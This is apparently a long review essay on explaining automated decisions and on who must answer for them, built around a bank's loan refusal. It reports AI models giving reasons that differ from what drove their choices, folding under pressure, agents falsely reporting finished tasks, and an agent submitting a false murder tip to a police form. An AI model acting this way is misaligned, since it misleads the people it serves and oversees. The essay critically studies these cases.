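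Peters finds support in follow-ups to the card trick with the photographs. When participants chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. Strandberg and colleagues had participants rate a policy statement, then misled some of them into thinking they had endorsed the opposite view. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for that view. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

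This is an advantage of human answers, but it concerns future decisions. Suppose a loan officer refuses the baker because of her address but sincerely tells her that her takings are too seasonal. If he then holds himself to that reason, he will start refusing ice-cream sellers too. His explanation will have become a good guide to his later decisions, but it will still be false about why he refused the baker, and the ice-cream sellers will be worse off because of a reason he made up.

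Peters argues that people usually live up to their stated reasons, because accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. That is weak evidence in a bank, where each customer sees only her own file and so couldn't notice an inconsistency. But he says this tendency is likely to be strongest where people check one another's decisions closely, as in medicine and the courts.

Peters thinks that people try to live up to the explanations they give, but that nothing similar happens when one program explains the decisions of another, as LIME and SHAP do. For example, a system might use a prisoner's ethnicity to predict that he will reoffend, while the explanation cites his age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it, because the explaining program has no influence on the one that decides. Engineers could force the deciding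 program to follow the explanations, but they would probably lose the accuracy they chose a complex model for. Peters fears that people will trust such explanations too much, because they are used to explanations from other people, who do try to live up to them.

A language model, by contrast, uses the same network to write the decision and the reason, and the reason stays in the conversation, where it can influence the next decision. Models tend to stick to answers labelled as their own, although Wu found that most also changed their answers when someone objected. The model won't have that reason in a new conversation about another applicant unless the bank supplies it. Otherwise, any consistency between the two decisions has to come from the model's training.

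### Do models choose by the reasons they give?

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured how consistent such decisions are. They asked models from four families to choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that each scored low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. Each option in a pair was better than the other on at least one attribute. For each choice, the models named the attribute that had mattered most.

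The researchers used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{f} \beta_f\, d_f$$

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, and *d_f* is A's level on attribute *f* minus B's, with low, medium and high counted as −1, 0 and 1. *β_f* is the attribute's weight, and *β_0* allows for a general preference for whichever option comes first. The product *β_f d_f* is the attribute's contribution to the choice, and the researchers treated the attribute that contributed most in favour of the predicted option as the real driver.

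Suppose safety has a weight of 0.9 and efficacy 1.5, and two drugs are equal in other respects. Drug A is high on safety and drug B is low, a difference of two steps, which contributes 1.8 in A's favour. B is one step better on efficacy, which contributes 1.5 in B's favour. The model should lean towards A because of its safety, although each step of efficacy counts for more.

On 100 new problems for each kind of decision, the formula correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute a model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. This match rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with it. Extended reasoning raised the rate in three of the four families and lowered it in the fourth.

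When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named it, which suggests they weren't naming attributes at random. But they showed little sign of special insight into their own choices. When the researchers asked each model to rate how decisive each attribute was, in a fresh conversation and without making a choice, the top-rated attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time. The reasons the models had given for their actual choices matched it about as often.

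Some of the mismatches may come from the formula, which is based on the assumption that a model adds up weighted differences. Morris and colleagues found that researchers who assume this about people mark some accurate reports as wrong. Even so, anyone who used a model's stated reason to predict its next choice would often be wrong.

Studies of values have had similar results. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state in general terms with their choices in detailed scenarios, and Freedman and Toni report that it found substantial divergence. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas twice, first without and then with the values behind each option stated. More encouragingly, larger models and those with more alignment training generally changed their decisions less often. Results also depend on how researchers ask the questions,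 which is the subject of *Mind the Gap* (2026).

These experiments show that models' choices often don't match their stated reasons, but they don't test Peters's claim that giving a reason helps to reduce the mismatch. To test it, researchers would have to compare a model that had given a reason with an identical one that hadn't, and see whether the first was more likely to follow that reason in later cases.

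A bank could already log every reason its model gives to a customer and flag any later decision that conflicts with one. If the model refused a baker a loan because of seasonal takings and then approved a similar business with the same pattern of sales, an employee would have to review both files. This might work better than relying on a loan officer to remember what he had told customers. But the bank, rather than the model, would be keeping the commitment to apply those reasons consistently, and customers would be right to criticise the bank if it failed to do so.

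### Having something to lose

Vallor and Vierkant argue that people care about such criticism because they are vulnerable to one another. In their example of the faulty diagnosis, the patient's health is at risk, but so are the doctor's reputation, confidence, income and professional standing. A machine has nothing of this kind to lose. They call this imbalance a vulnerability gap, and they think it is a more serious obstacle to machine responsibility than the lack of knowledge and control that worried Matthias.

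They support this with a variation on the same example. Suppose the doctor used an AI system that she had invented, built and deployed alone. She might have no idea why it got the diagnosis wrong, yet nobody would doubt that she had to answer to the patient. So an unexplained decision needn't leave a gap if someone with something to lose is clearly connected to it.

The connection matters as much as the vulnerability. In another of their examples, an airline's automated systems leave a passenger stranded, and she goes to the desk. Her anger can hurt the agent, but he didn't cause the problem and has no power to solve it. Shouting at him would make him miserable without making anyone more responsible. The employee who reads the baker her score is in much the same position.

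Vallor and Vierkant argue that good behaviour isn't the whole aim of holding someone responsible. Steering an asteroid away from the Earth makes the asteroid safer, but we wouldn't call it more responsible. They use this argument against the possible objection that engineers can improve a machine without making it feel bad, and against Dane Gogoshin, who holds that a machine is a responsible agent if it reliably behaves according to moral norms, however it came to do so.

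Altehenger and Menges argue more cautiously that blaming machines could help correct them, without claiming that machines deserve blame. A system might detect that people keep blaming it and alert a human supervisor, who would review the complaints and adjust its priorities. Or it might learn directly from a large collection of complaints. They think a machine could even respond to blame better than a person, who may agree that he was wrong and then do it again out of weakness, or start blaming somebody else.

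Blame can also be worthwhile when its target never responds. People still condemn slaveholders who died long ago, and in doing so affirm their own values and stand up for the victims. Pedestrians could likewise protest against a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of pedestrian safety. This gives the baker a good reason to complain publicly about the software, but it doesn't make the software answerable, because the complaint can be worthwhile without a reply.

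Correction by a supervisor works only as well as the supervisor's judgement. A customer who lied on his application may be just as angry about being refused as the baker is, and someone has to recognise that only the baker's complaint is justified. A system that learned from complaints without making this distinction might learn to placate whoever complained most. This is a realistic danger with language models, which readily abandon a choice under pressure. Vallor and Vierkant can fairly say that in such cases any moral understanding belongs to the people who judge which complaints are justified.

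Their position would be harder to defend if a model learned to do the sorting itself and could reliably recognise justified complaints of a kind that was not in its training data. They would presumably still deny that it understood the complaints, because they think machines have no access to concern, need or obligation. But they say this is obvious, so the paper offers little to persuade a critic who thinks understanding is a matter of what a system can do.

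Correction has a limit however that dispute is settled. Vallor and Vierkant allow that something else might replace blame in getting people to follow norms, but they think that people who can hurt each other also build trust and learn about themselves by talking about what went wrong. They don't measure this benefit. Altehenger and Menges accept that current systems can't take a full part in such a conversation, which may involve asking for forgiveness.

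If the bank retrains the software to remove the penalty for addresses east of the river, the next applicant from there will get a fairer decision. But the bank could correct the fault completely without ever contacting the baker, who was refused under the old version, to tell her whether it now thinks that refusal was wrong.

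## How an interface turns information into an answer

The baker can't read the bank's records, so she learns about her refusal only through an interface, such as a letter, a phone line or a chatbot. The same records can produce a good answer or a useless one, depending on the interface.

Suppose the bank builds a chatbot to answer customers properly. It would have to recognise that the baker is asking for reasons, check who she is, work out what she had expected, find the relevant evidence and choose how much of it to tell her. It would also have to take follow-up questions and pass on any challenge it couldn't settle.

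### Working out what someone is asking

People often ask for reasons without using the word "why". If the baker writes "But I've never missed a payment", she is challenging the refusal, and a chatbot reply that congratulates her doesn't address that challenge.

It is harder to tell what she is comparing the refusal with. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to one another. He concluded that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened instead of something else, usually whatever they had expected. Philosophers call this alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either.

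People often leave the foil unsaid and rely on the listener to guess it. An interface could avoid guessing by explaining why the bank refused the baker rather than not refusing her, but Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, says this amounts to listing every cause. Miller suggests asking the person for the foil, or inferring it from what is unusual about the case.

The foil can be another outcome, another case or another time. Three people asking about the baker's file might each have a different one in mind. The answers below use her earlier scores, an invented florist and an invented older version of the software.

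| Who asks | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The baker | Why did you refuse me instead of approving the loan? | Your income was too low. With an adequate income you would have got the loan, even with your short credit history. |
| A loan officer | Why did the software refuse her but approve a florist with an equally short history? | The florist had an adequate income. A short history alone costs 0.10, but together with a low income it costs 0.50. |
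| A developer | Why do the two problems together cost 0.50 now, when they cost 0.30 in the last version? | The new training data contained many more defaults by borrowers with both problems. |

The baker needs an answer she can act on, while the developer needs one that helps fix the software. The chatbot has to identify who is asking before it replies, because the loan officer's answer would show the baker another customer's finances. If the loan officer can overrule the software, he also needs to know how often it is wrong about applicants like the baker.

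### How much to say

Miller found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes and treat those as the explanation, and a foil, the alternative they compare the event with, helps them choose. In his example, software sorts pictures of insects and spiders. Six legs are enough to explain why it labelled a picture a beetle instead of a spider. Without the spider as a foil, the explanation would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers.

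He therefore distinguishes explaining a decision from displaying its causes. If the bank sent the baker a SHAP value for each of 20 inputs, she would have to work out the explanation herself. He also found that statistical explanations are unsatisfying unless they include a cause. "Applicants like you default more often" would leave her wondering why they do.

A short explanation can influence what people intend to do. The Psychonomic Society's *A little explanation goes a long way (and further than facts)* describes a study in which people said what they would do if they dropped their last few days of antibiotics down the drain. Of those who had received an explanation, 66% said they would get a replacement prescription, compared with fewer than 50% in the other two groups. Weisman and Markman, who reviewed this and similar cases, warn that irrelevant detail can obscure the main message.

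The causes also need to fit together. *New theory on explanatory completeness* summarises work by Joanna Korman and a colleague, who propose that people find an explanation complete when they can combine its causes into a single model. A letter that lists "low income" and "short credit history" as separate points doesn't show the baker how they are related. It would be better to tell her that the software treats the two together as much worse than either alone. But an explanation can seem complete when it isn't, and a coherent explanation based on her income could leave out her postcode.

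In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested how much an explanation should contain. They distinguished soundness, which is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, from completeness, which is how much of the system the whole explanation covers. Soundness is close to faithfulness, the term used in earlier sections.

The researchers recruited 17 people with no background in computer science and recommended up to eight songs to each. The recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to pick songs. As the music played, a researcher gave the participants explanations on paper and asked why they thought the system had chosen each song.

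One group got explanations that were very sound and very complete, and another got explanations that were moderately sound and moderately complete. A third group got sound explanations that left a lot out. The last group got explanations that covered the whole system but explained each song by a single feature, such as loudness, when the system had used several.

Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. People with the fullest explanations achieved three of the four highest scores, while most of those with middling explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the middling ones to work best. Sound but incomplete explanations also worked badly. People who received complete but unsound explanations thought them well worth the effort but trusted them least,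 and one couldn't understand why the system kept going back to loudness.

Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. The baker might similarly suspect that the bank had looked at her social media, so a good answer may have to mention what the software didn't use.

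The experiment had only four or five people in each group, too few to establish which kind of explanation is best in general. Its participants were also trying to learn how a system worked, in sessions of up to two hours. That makes them more like the loan officer, who will see hundreds of the software's decisions and has good reason to study it, than the baker, who wants to know about one. The chatbot could give her the short contrastive answer and let her ask for more, much as Kulesza and colleagues suggest letting people move from a concrete explanation to a more general one.

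### Keeping the reply true to the evidence

Once the chatbot has found the evidence, it has to put it into words, and a language model may misstate it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a design that prevents this, in an assistant that answers questions about a program that predicts heart disease. If a doctor asks which factors contributed most to the prediction for patient 42, a language model selects the analyses to run and writes a message saying what it is about to do. Separate software then runs the analyses and displays the results in wording that people wrote beforehand. The software doesn't send the results to the language model, so the model can't misreport them and the company that runs it doesn't receive the patient's data.

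The drawback is less flexibility, because a model without access to the result can't explain it more simply to a worried patient or point out that it looks odd.

Barbu and colleagues compared the assistant with a conventional dashboard of charts and menus. Both used the same prediction program and explanation methods, so any difference had to come from the interface. The five participants, who all had healthcare backgrounds, found the assistant easier to start with and its answers more clearly about the patient in question. The dashboard let them see one patient and the overall pattern together. All three who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the two interfaces. Five people are too few to show which interface leads to better decisions, but the preference for a combined tool makes sense because a chatbot's usefulness is limited by the questions people think to ask.

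### Follow-up questions and complaints

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers argue that follow-up questions matter more than the initial explanation. They point out that people invent reasons too, and that we cope by cross-examining one another and checking whether the answers stay consistent. They recommend treating AI systems the same way, for example by asking a system how a different assumption would affect its answer.

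This would suit a loan officer who uses the software every day. A system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable or even deceptive. Language models also often change their answers when someone objects. So when the baker asks "What if I earned more?", the chatbot should rerun her file rather than rely on a language model's guess.

Some follow-up questions have no answer in the baker's file. In an imaginary dialogue of Miller's, a user asks why picture-sorting software labelled an animal a spider, then how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and finally why it didn't consider an octopus. The software replies that its job is only to classify arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. That answer is about why people built the software. If the baker asks why the bank lets software decide at all, the chatbot can repeat a policy, but only people at the bank can defend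 it.

The University of Edinburgh's *Making systems answer* project designed an interface around such exchanges. Its members came from philosophy, law, computer science and related fields, and included Vallor and Vierkant. *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*, by Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, starts from the observation that people often don't understand what caused their own behaviour but can still answer for it by talking to those it affected. The paper also counts reforms and compensation as answers.

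To find out what answers people want from automated systems, the team held 12 preliminary conversations and 13 interviews with people working in health, finance and government. They also ran four focus groups of eight people, one of them with members of the public. In the early findings, people wanted to know how a system works, why it does what it does and who else relies on it. Knowing who else relies on it mattered most in health, where patients might ask whether their own doctor uses the system often. When little was at stake, people would accept answers from the system itself if they were concise, allowed for dialogue, and were either accurate or open about how accurate they could be. Organisations agreed that answers were important, but based their ideas of what people wanted on experience from before they used such systems.

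*Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability* (Hatherall and Sethi, 2025) analysed the focus groups in more detail. People often needed answers about what a system would do in future and how it reflected the organisation's values. The public and the professionals also disagreed about what counted as harm. A bank that let its staff decide which questions the chatbot should handle could therefore leave out some that matter to customers. These studies record which answers people say they want, but those answers may not help them.

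The Edinburgh team also built a prototype. *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the real case of Kathryn, a woman with endometriosis. Hospital staff stopped her opioid painkillers because software had given her a high risk score for addiction. She later discovered that the score included prescriptions for her pets.

In their example, a chatbot explains the score to her and invites her to challenge the reasons. When she says the information is wrong, it connects her with a staff member. The hospital checks the records and restarts her treatment, and the chatbot then discusses a remedy, which could be money or a promise to change the software. If the new decision also needs explaining, the conversation starts again.

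The chatbot sends the complaint to people who can decide whether to restart the treatment, using a list of roles and names that the hospital has supplied. It doesn't make that decision itself. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026), which studies AI in end-of-life planning and emotional support, likewise recommends a route to a person and a clear statement of who has the authority to decide. If the baker says the credit file isn't hers, the chatbot should send the conversation and the disputed entry to someone who can reopen her application, and tell her who that is.

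Kathryn's conversation was a scripted demonstration, so it shows that engineers can build such a chatbot, but not that a real hospital would respond so quickly. The hospital can also decide that changing a decision would cost too much. The team's next steps included simulations and workshops with companies.

### Explanations that make people too trusting

A good interface should help people notice when the software is wrong. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had language models write plain-language descriptions of seven kinds of explanatory chart, including those that SHAP and LIME produce. The descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. But people can feel they understand a decision, and trust it more, even when it is wrong.

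*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well explanations help people judge a model's answers. 301 participants read answers to exam and trivia questions from three models that are now old, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but people who read the models' usual explanations scored only 59% or 60%. The explanations mostly failed to convey the useful information the models had about their own reliability.

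When the researchers then varied the explanations, longer ones made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

Matching the wording to the model's internal probability worked better. When the researchers counted only the cases where "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability and "I am sure" a high one, people's estimates were closer to the truth. However, their own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate.

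*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who couldn't check the answers themselves. School leavers, in five groups of 25, judged a model's solutions to eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, four of which the model had got wrong. They earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

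| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided argument persuaded people without informing them. That conclusion is a little harsh, because both raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. Each group also made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. Still, only the group that read arguments on both sides accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers than the group that saw no explanation.

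Earlier experiments that they cite support the same conclusion. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system, whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while giving sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw an unfaithful explanation on its own trusted it as much as a genuine one.

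Explanations can also improve judgment. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that asked them to evaluate trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%. People who are persuaded by explanations will do better when the explanations are mostly right and worse when mostly wrong, so an interface needs testing on cases where the software has made a mistake.

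The bank could also use the two-sided format. A letter that told the baker what had counted in her favour, and why it wasn't enough, would come closer to the "instead of" reasons that Shoemaker requires and give her something specific to dispute. A loan officer reviewing her case would see the best argument for overruling the software next to its recommendation.

### Who chooses what the baker hears

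The bank might not want to give her that argument. Miller notes that the person explaining a decision may want to be trusted, while the listener wants to understand it. He adds that persuading someone could sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause, for instance if it leads them to do something beneficial. A patient who takes the right medicine for a slightly wrong reason may be no worse off. But if the baker accepts a refusal she could have overturned, she loses a loan to the benefit of the bank, which avoids a complaint.

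This can happen without anyone at the bank lying. Suppose its managers judge the chatbot by customer satisfaction and how few customers appeal. Engineers try several versions and keep the one with the best figures. Based on the evidence from Steyvers and colleagues, that version may well give longer and more confident explanations, even if they don't help customers spot mistakes. Hatherall (2024), in *Regulation of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, criticises the assumption that trust will inevitably rise as a system becomes more transparent. The bank could make the reverse mistake and take rising trust as proof that its chatbot is transparent.

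The bank also chooses the foil when the baker doesn't supply one, and that choice can determine whether the answer mentions her credit history. A chatbot's suggested questions can steer her too. The heart-disease assistant and the Edinburgh chatbot both suggest questions, which helps people who don't know where to begin. But if the bank's list includes "How can I improve my score?" and not "Did my postcode count?", few customers will ask about postcodes.

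AI companies make similar choices about their models. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The companies may have good reasons for this, but users can't tell what the summary leaves out.

Chen, Li and colleagues offer a better standard in their computational model of explanation. Their ideal explainer works out what the person asking already believes, then changes those beliefs in whatever way will benefit her most. A chatbot could work out what the baker believes just as well but use that knowledge to benefit the bank. To hold the bank to the better standard, a regulator could measure whether customers who used the chatbot found more errors in their files, or made better decisions about reapplying, than customers who got only the letter.

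A loan officer may also protect his employer, but a customer can then try a franker colleague. A chatbot can leave out the same fact for every customer. An auditor could test for this by inventing an applicant whom the software refuses only because of her postcode, posing as her to ask the chatbot why, and checking whether it mentions the postcode. The auditor could repeat the test with different wordings of the question, and whenever the bank changes the chatbot.

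## Which people must answer, and what the law requires

An auditor who discovers that the bank's chatbot left a postcode out of its explanation still has to find someone at the bank to answer for it. The engineers who built the chatbot, the managers who approved it and the employee on the phone may each blame one of the others.

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that the people who develop and use an AI system owe an answer to anyone it affects. The machine's explanation matters because it helps them give that answer. On this view, a list of SHAP values or a chatbot's summary is material for the employee who has to explain the decision to the person affected.

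Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible agents and doesn't argue for it in this paper, so Tigard needn't accept his starting point. But his case for explanations is useful even without that assumption. The usual argument is that people can't act responsibly unless they know what they are doing, which includes knowing the tools they use. Coeckelbergh adds that the people affected by a decision are entitled to ask why it was made. A banker who can't say why the software recommends refusing a loan doesn't fully know what he is doing, and he can't answer a customer who asks for the reason.

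Finding the right person can be difficult. Many people contribute to a system over the years, and some have left before it does any harm. Others built it for a different purpose, as when the police adopt face recognition that engineers developed for hospitals. After a plane crash, investigators may have to establish how a faulty sensor interacted with the autopilot before they know whose work to question. Some of the people involved will also want to play down their part. The bank therefore needs to record who chose the old loans, who tested the software and who set the cutoff, as well as the baker's score.

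Coeckelbergh thinks staff can choose what a customer needs to know rather than explain everything, provided that the system is transparent enough for that purpose and they are willing and able to imagine what she might ask. He also questions whether we should automate decisions that happen so fast that "the 'Why?' always comes too late", as in some military defence and high-frequency trading. A bank can't use speed as a reason not to explain its decision on an oven loan, since the loan can wait a day.

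### A recommendation without reasons

Suppose the bank uses the software only for advice and gives a loan officer the final say. The officer will be easy to identify, but he may not be able to answer for the decision. Baum, Mantel and colleagues explain why in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), using the example of Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a management job.

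If software rejects April without human involvement, there may be a responsibility gap, for example if the developers built the least biased system anyone could. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make most such decisions. They allow exceptions where there is no time to hand over control, as in some self-driving cars, or where little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

Putting Herbert in charge doesn't solve the problem by itself. A woman who turns on a light and, by a freak accident, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution, because she couldn't have known she was causing it. Similarly, if Herbert follows a biased recommendation from software that a reputable body has certified, he knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could change that. If it lists her university,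 hobbies and zip code, he may notice that the university is historically Black and check how the software ranks similar candidates.

Reasons are needed most when Herbert and the software disagree. Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three, because she has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The software ranks her in the top ten but not the top three. It may be biased against her, or it may have found that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, and his own reasons aren't strong enough to dismiss the software's advice, so either choice will be arbitrary.

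Baum and colleagues argue that such disagreements matter even if they are rare, because advice can improve Herbert's decisions only when it differs from what he would have done anyway. Without reasons, they argue, the software is pointless when he agrees with it and leaves him guessing when he doesn't. That overstates the problem a little, because Herbert could sometimes go by the software's track record. They accept this, but point out that success in hiring is hard to measure. Lenders have better information, since they at least find out which borrowers repaid.

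The argument also depends on the software giving its real reasons. Baum and colleagues specify that an explanation must cite information that contributed to the recommendation, and the language models in Freedman and Toni's experiments often failed to do this. A plausible but inaccurate reason could be worse for Herbert than no reason, because he would think he had resolved the disagreement. He would also be the obvious person to blame. Lima and colleagues warn that people who use these systems may absorb responsibility that belongs to the designers, simply because they are closest to the harmful decision.

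### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues want April to have someone to blame. Kiener has made two proposals about how people can owe an answer without deserving blame.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist. He suggests that someone can make himself answerable for harm caused by an AI system by saying that he is, much as making a promise creates an obligation that wasn't there before. This benefits the person harmed, because she is now owed an explanation instead of having to hope for one as a favour, and she can decide whether to insist on it. Without that, Kiener thinks, her injury would be treated like damage to an object, as a matter for the insurers.

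Only people who helped to develop or use the system can answer for it in this way. A stranger who offered to answer would have nothing to tell the victim and might insult her. No one can take on blame in the same way. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for anything her autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that it is inappropriate to blame her if she did nothing wrong, whatever she agreed to, and that she deserves blame without any agreement if she did do wrong.

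A manager at the bank could therefore tell the baker that he will answer for the decision to refuse her, even if he had no part in it. But he could also keep quiet. Kiener points out that if commanders could choose whether to accept liability, chance would determine whether anyone did. Kiener's own proposal has the same weakness, and he concedes that its effect may be limited.

Under Kiener's later theory, strict answerability, a person has no choice about whether to answer for a harm if he caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver must answer for the death because he caused it and all drivers have an obligation to guard against collisions.

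Kiener's argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach and can't, the reason still applies. He should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. The lorry driver had reasons to avoid hitting anyone, and part of the next best thing he can do now is to answer the parents' questions. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them further.

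Shoemaker disagrees, because nothing in the driver's judgement was faulty and he has no reason to drive differently in future. One could also say that the driver owes the parents information and compassion without being responsible for the death. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of what the driver owes them, but admits that his argument isn't conclusive.

Applied to AI, the theory makes many people answerable. Kiener imagines a self-driving car with software written by Carol. The software makes the car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Together, these choices cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, because sharing responsibility doesn't reduce each person's part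 of it. Engineers, testers and regulators who contributed must answer too, though those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer and may be the right people to ask first.

Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility where Matthias saw a gap. This may not help the baker much, because if ten people each owe her an answer, each can truthfully describe a small contribution, and she may never hear how those contributions led the bank to refuse her. Kiener recognises that abundance is hard to manage in practice. The bank could help by appointing one person to collect the answers and reply to her.

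### Delegating to an agent

Kiener's theory becomes more demanding when software acts all day on someone's behalf. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, and accepts or declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she checked each one, she might as well do the work herself.

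Checking a few decisions at random wouldn't be enough either, because decisions that are each reasonable may do harm together. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full slot. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away mostly students, whom she has a duty to supervise. It might also forward an unpublished manuscript to six people, with a sensible reason each time, and so circulate confidential work widely.

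Baum and colleagues say she should set out beforehand what they call a normative agenda, which states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she should read the agent's records, look for patterns she wouldn't endorse, and revise the agenda.

She therefore doesn't have to show that she foresaw or controlled each refusal if a student complains. She has to be able to explain why her instructions were adequate for someone in her position and why she checked the agent often enough, given the risks. She might justify the pattern by showing that the other meetings were more urgent. Or she might admit that the instructions should have protected time for students, but offer the excuse that she couldn't reasonably have known this. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody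 can reconstruct how the agent weighed a particular request.

Shoemaker would object that a person can't answer for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. One reply is that she had an opportunity earlier, when she chose her precautions. That reply is persuasive when precautions could have prevented the harm, but less so when no sensible precaution would have.

The company that supplied the agent may also have to answer. If the user never mentioned her students or never read the records, the failure is hers, but if she gave clear instructions and the agent ignored them, the company must explain why. Baum and colleagues add that if nobody can oversee an agent in this way, people should hold off on using it. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, so she can't rely on the agent's own reports of what it did.

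They acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could become a show of control that changes nothing. Their account also covers only an individual who supervises agents, and they say applying it to an institution would need further work. Most of the important cases, including the bank's, involve institutions.

### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model acting as an agent for the company, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the form indicated that the sender might have information about one of the cases, but the model had none. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

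CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after Claude submitted the tip. Anthropic published a report two days later. The tip had been marked as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

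The police complained to Anthropic, and Anthropic answered. Asking the model would have achieved little, because in a new conversation it would have had no record of the July task, and it couldn't have explained why people had let it act on live websites. The police couldn't have asked anyone sooner, because they didn't know that software had sent the tip. A right to demand an answer does little for someone who doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so in cases like this the people who run the system have to come forward before anyone asks.

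Anthropic's description of the task explains how the tip came about, but it doesn't justify the set-up. A model that must invent a task for a page that collects tips about murders is quite likely to invent a tip. In Baum and colleagues' terms, this looks like a failure to specify limits, because a simple ban on submitting forms would have prevented it. Anderson describes a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. That sounds more like a failure to comply with a limit. Anthropic built the models and gave them their tasks, so it had to answer for both kinds of failure.

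Anthropic called the impact of its models' unintended actions minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That change was probably a more useful answer to the police than any account of the model's reasoning. But it came late, and the lack of harm was partly due to the spam filter or an alert officer.

### Whom the public expects to answer

Many people seem to expect machines, as well as companies, to give reasons. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments on bail decisions, each with about 200 Americans. Participants read descriptions of eight real defendants from Florida. In one experiment, a judge followed advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the other, either the program or a judge decided alone. Participants then rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker on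 a seven-point scale.

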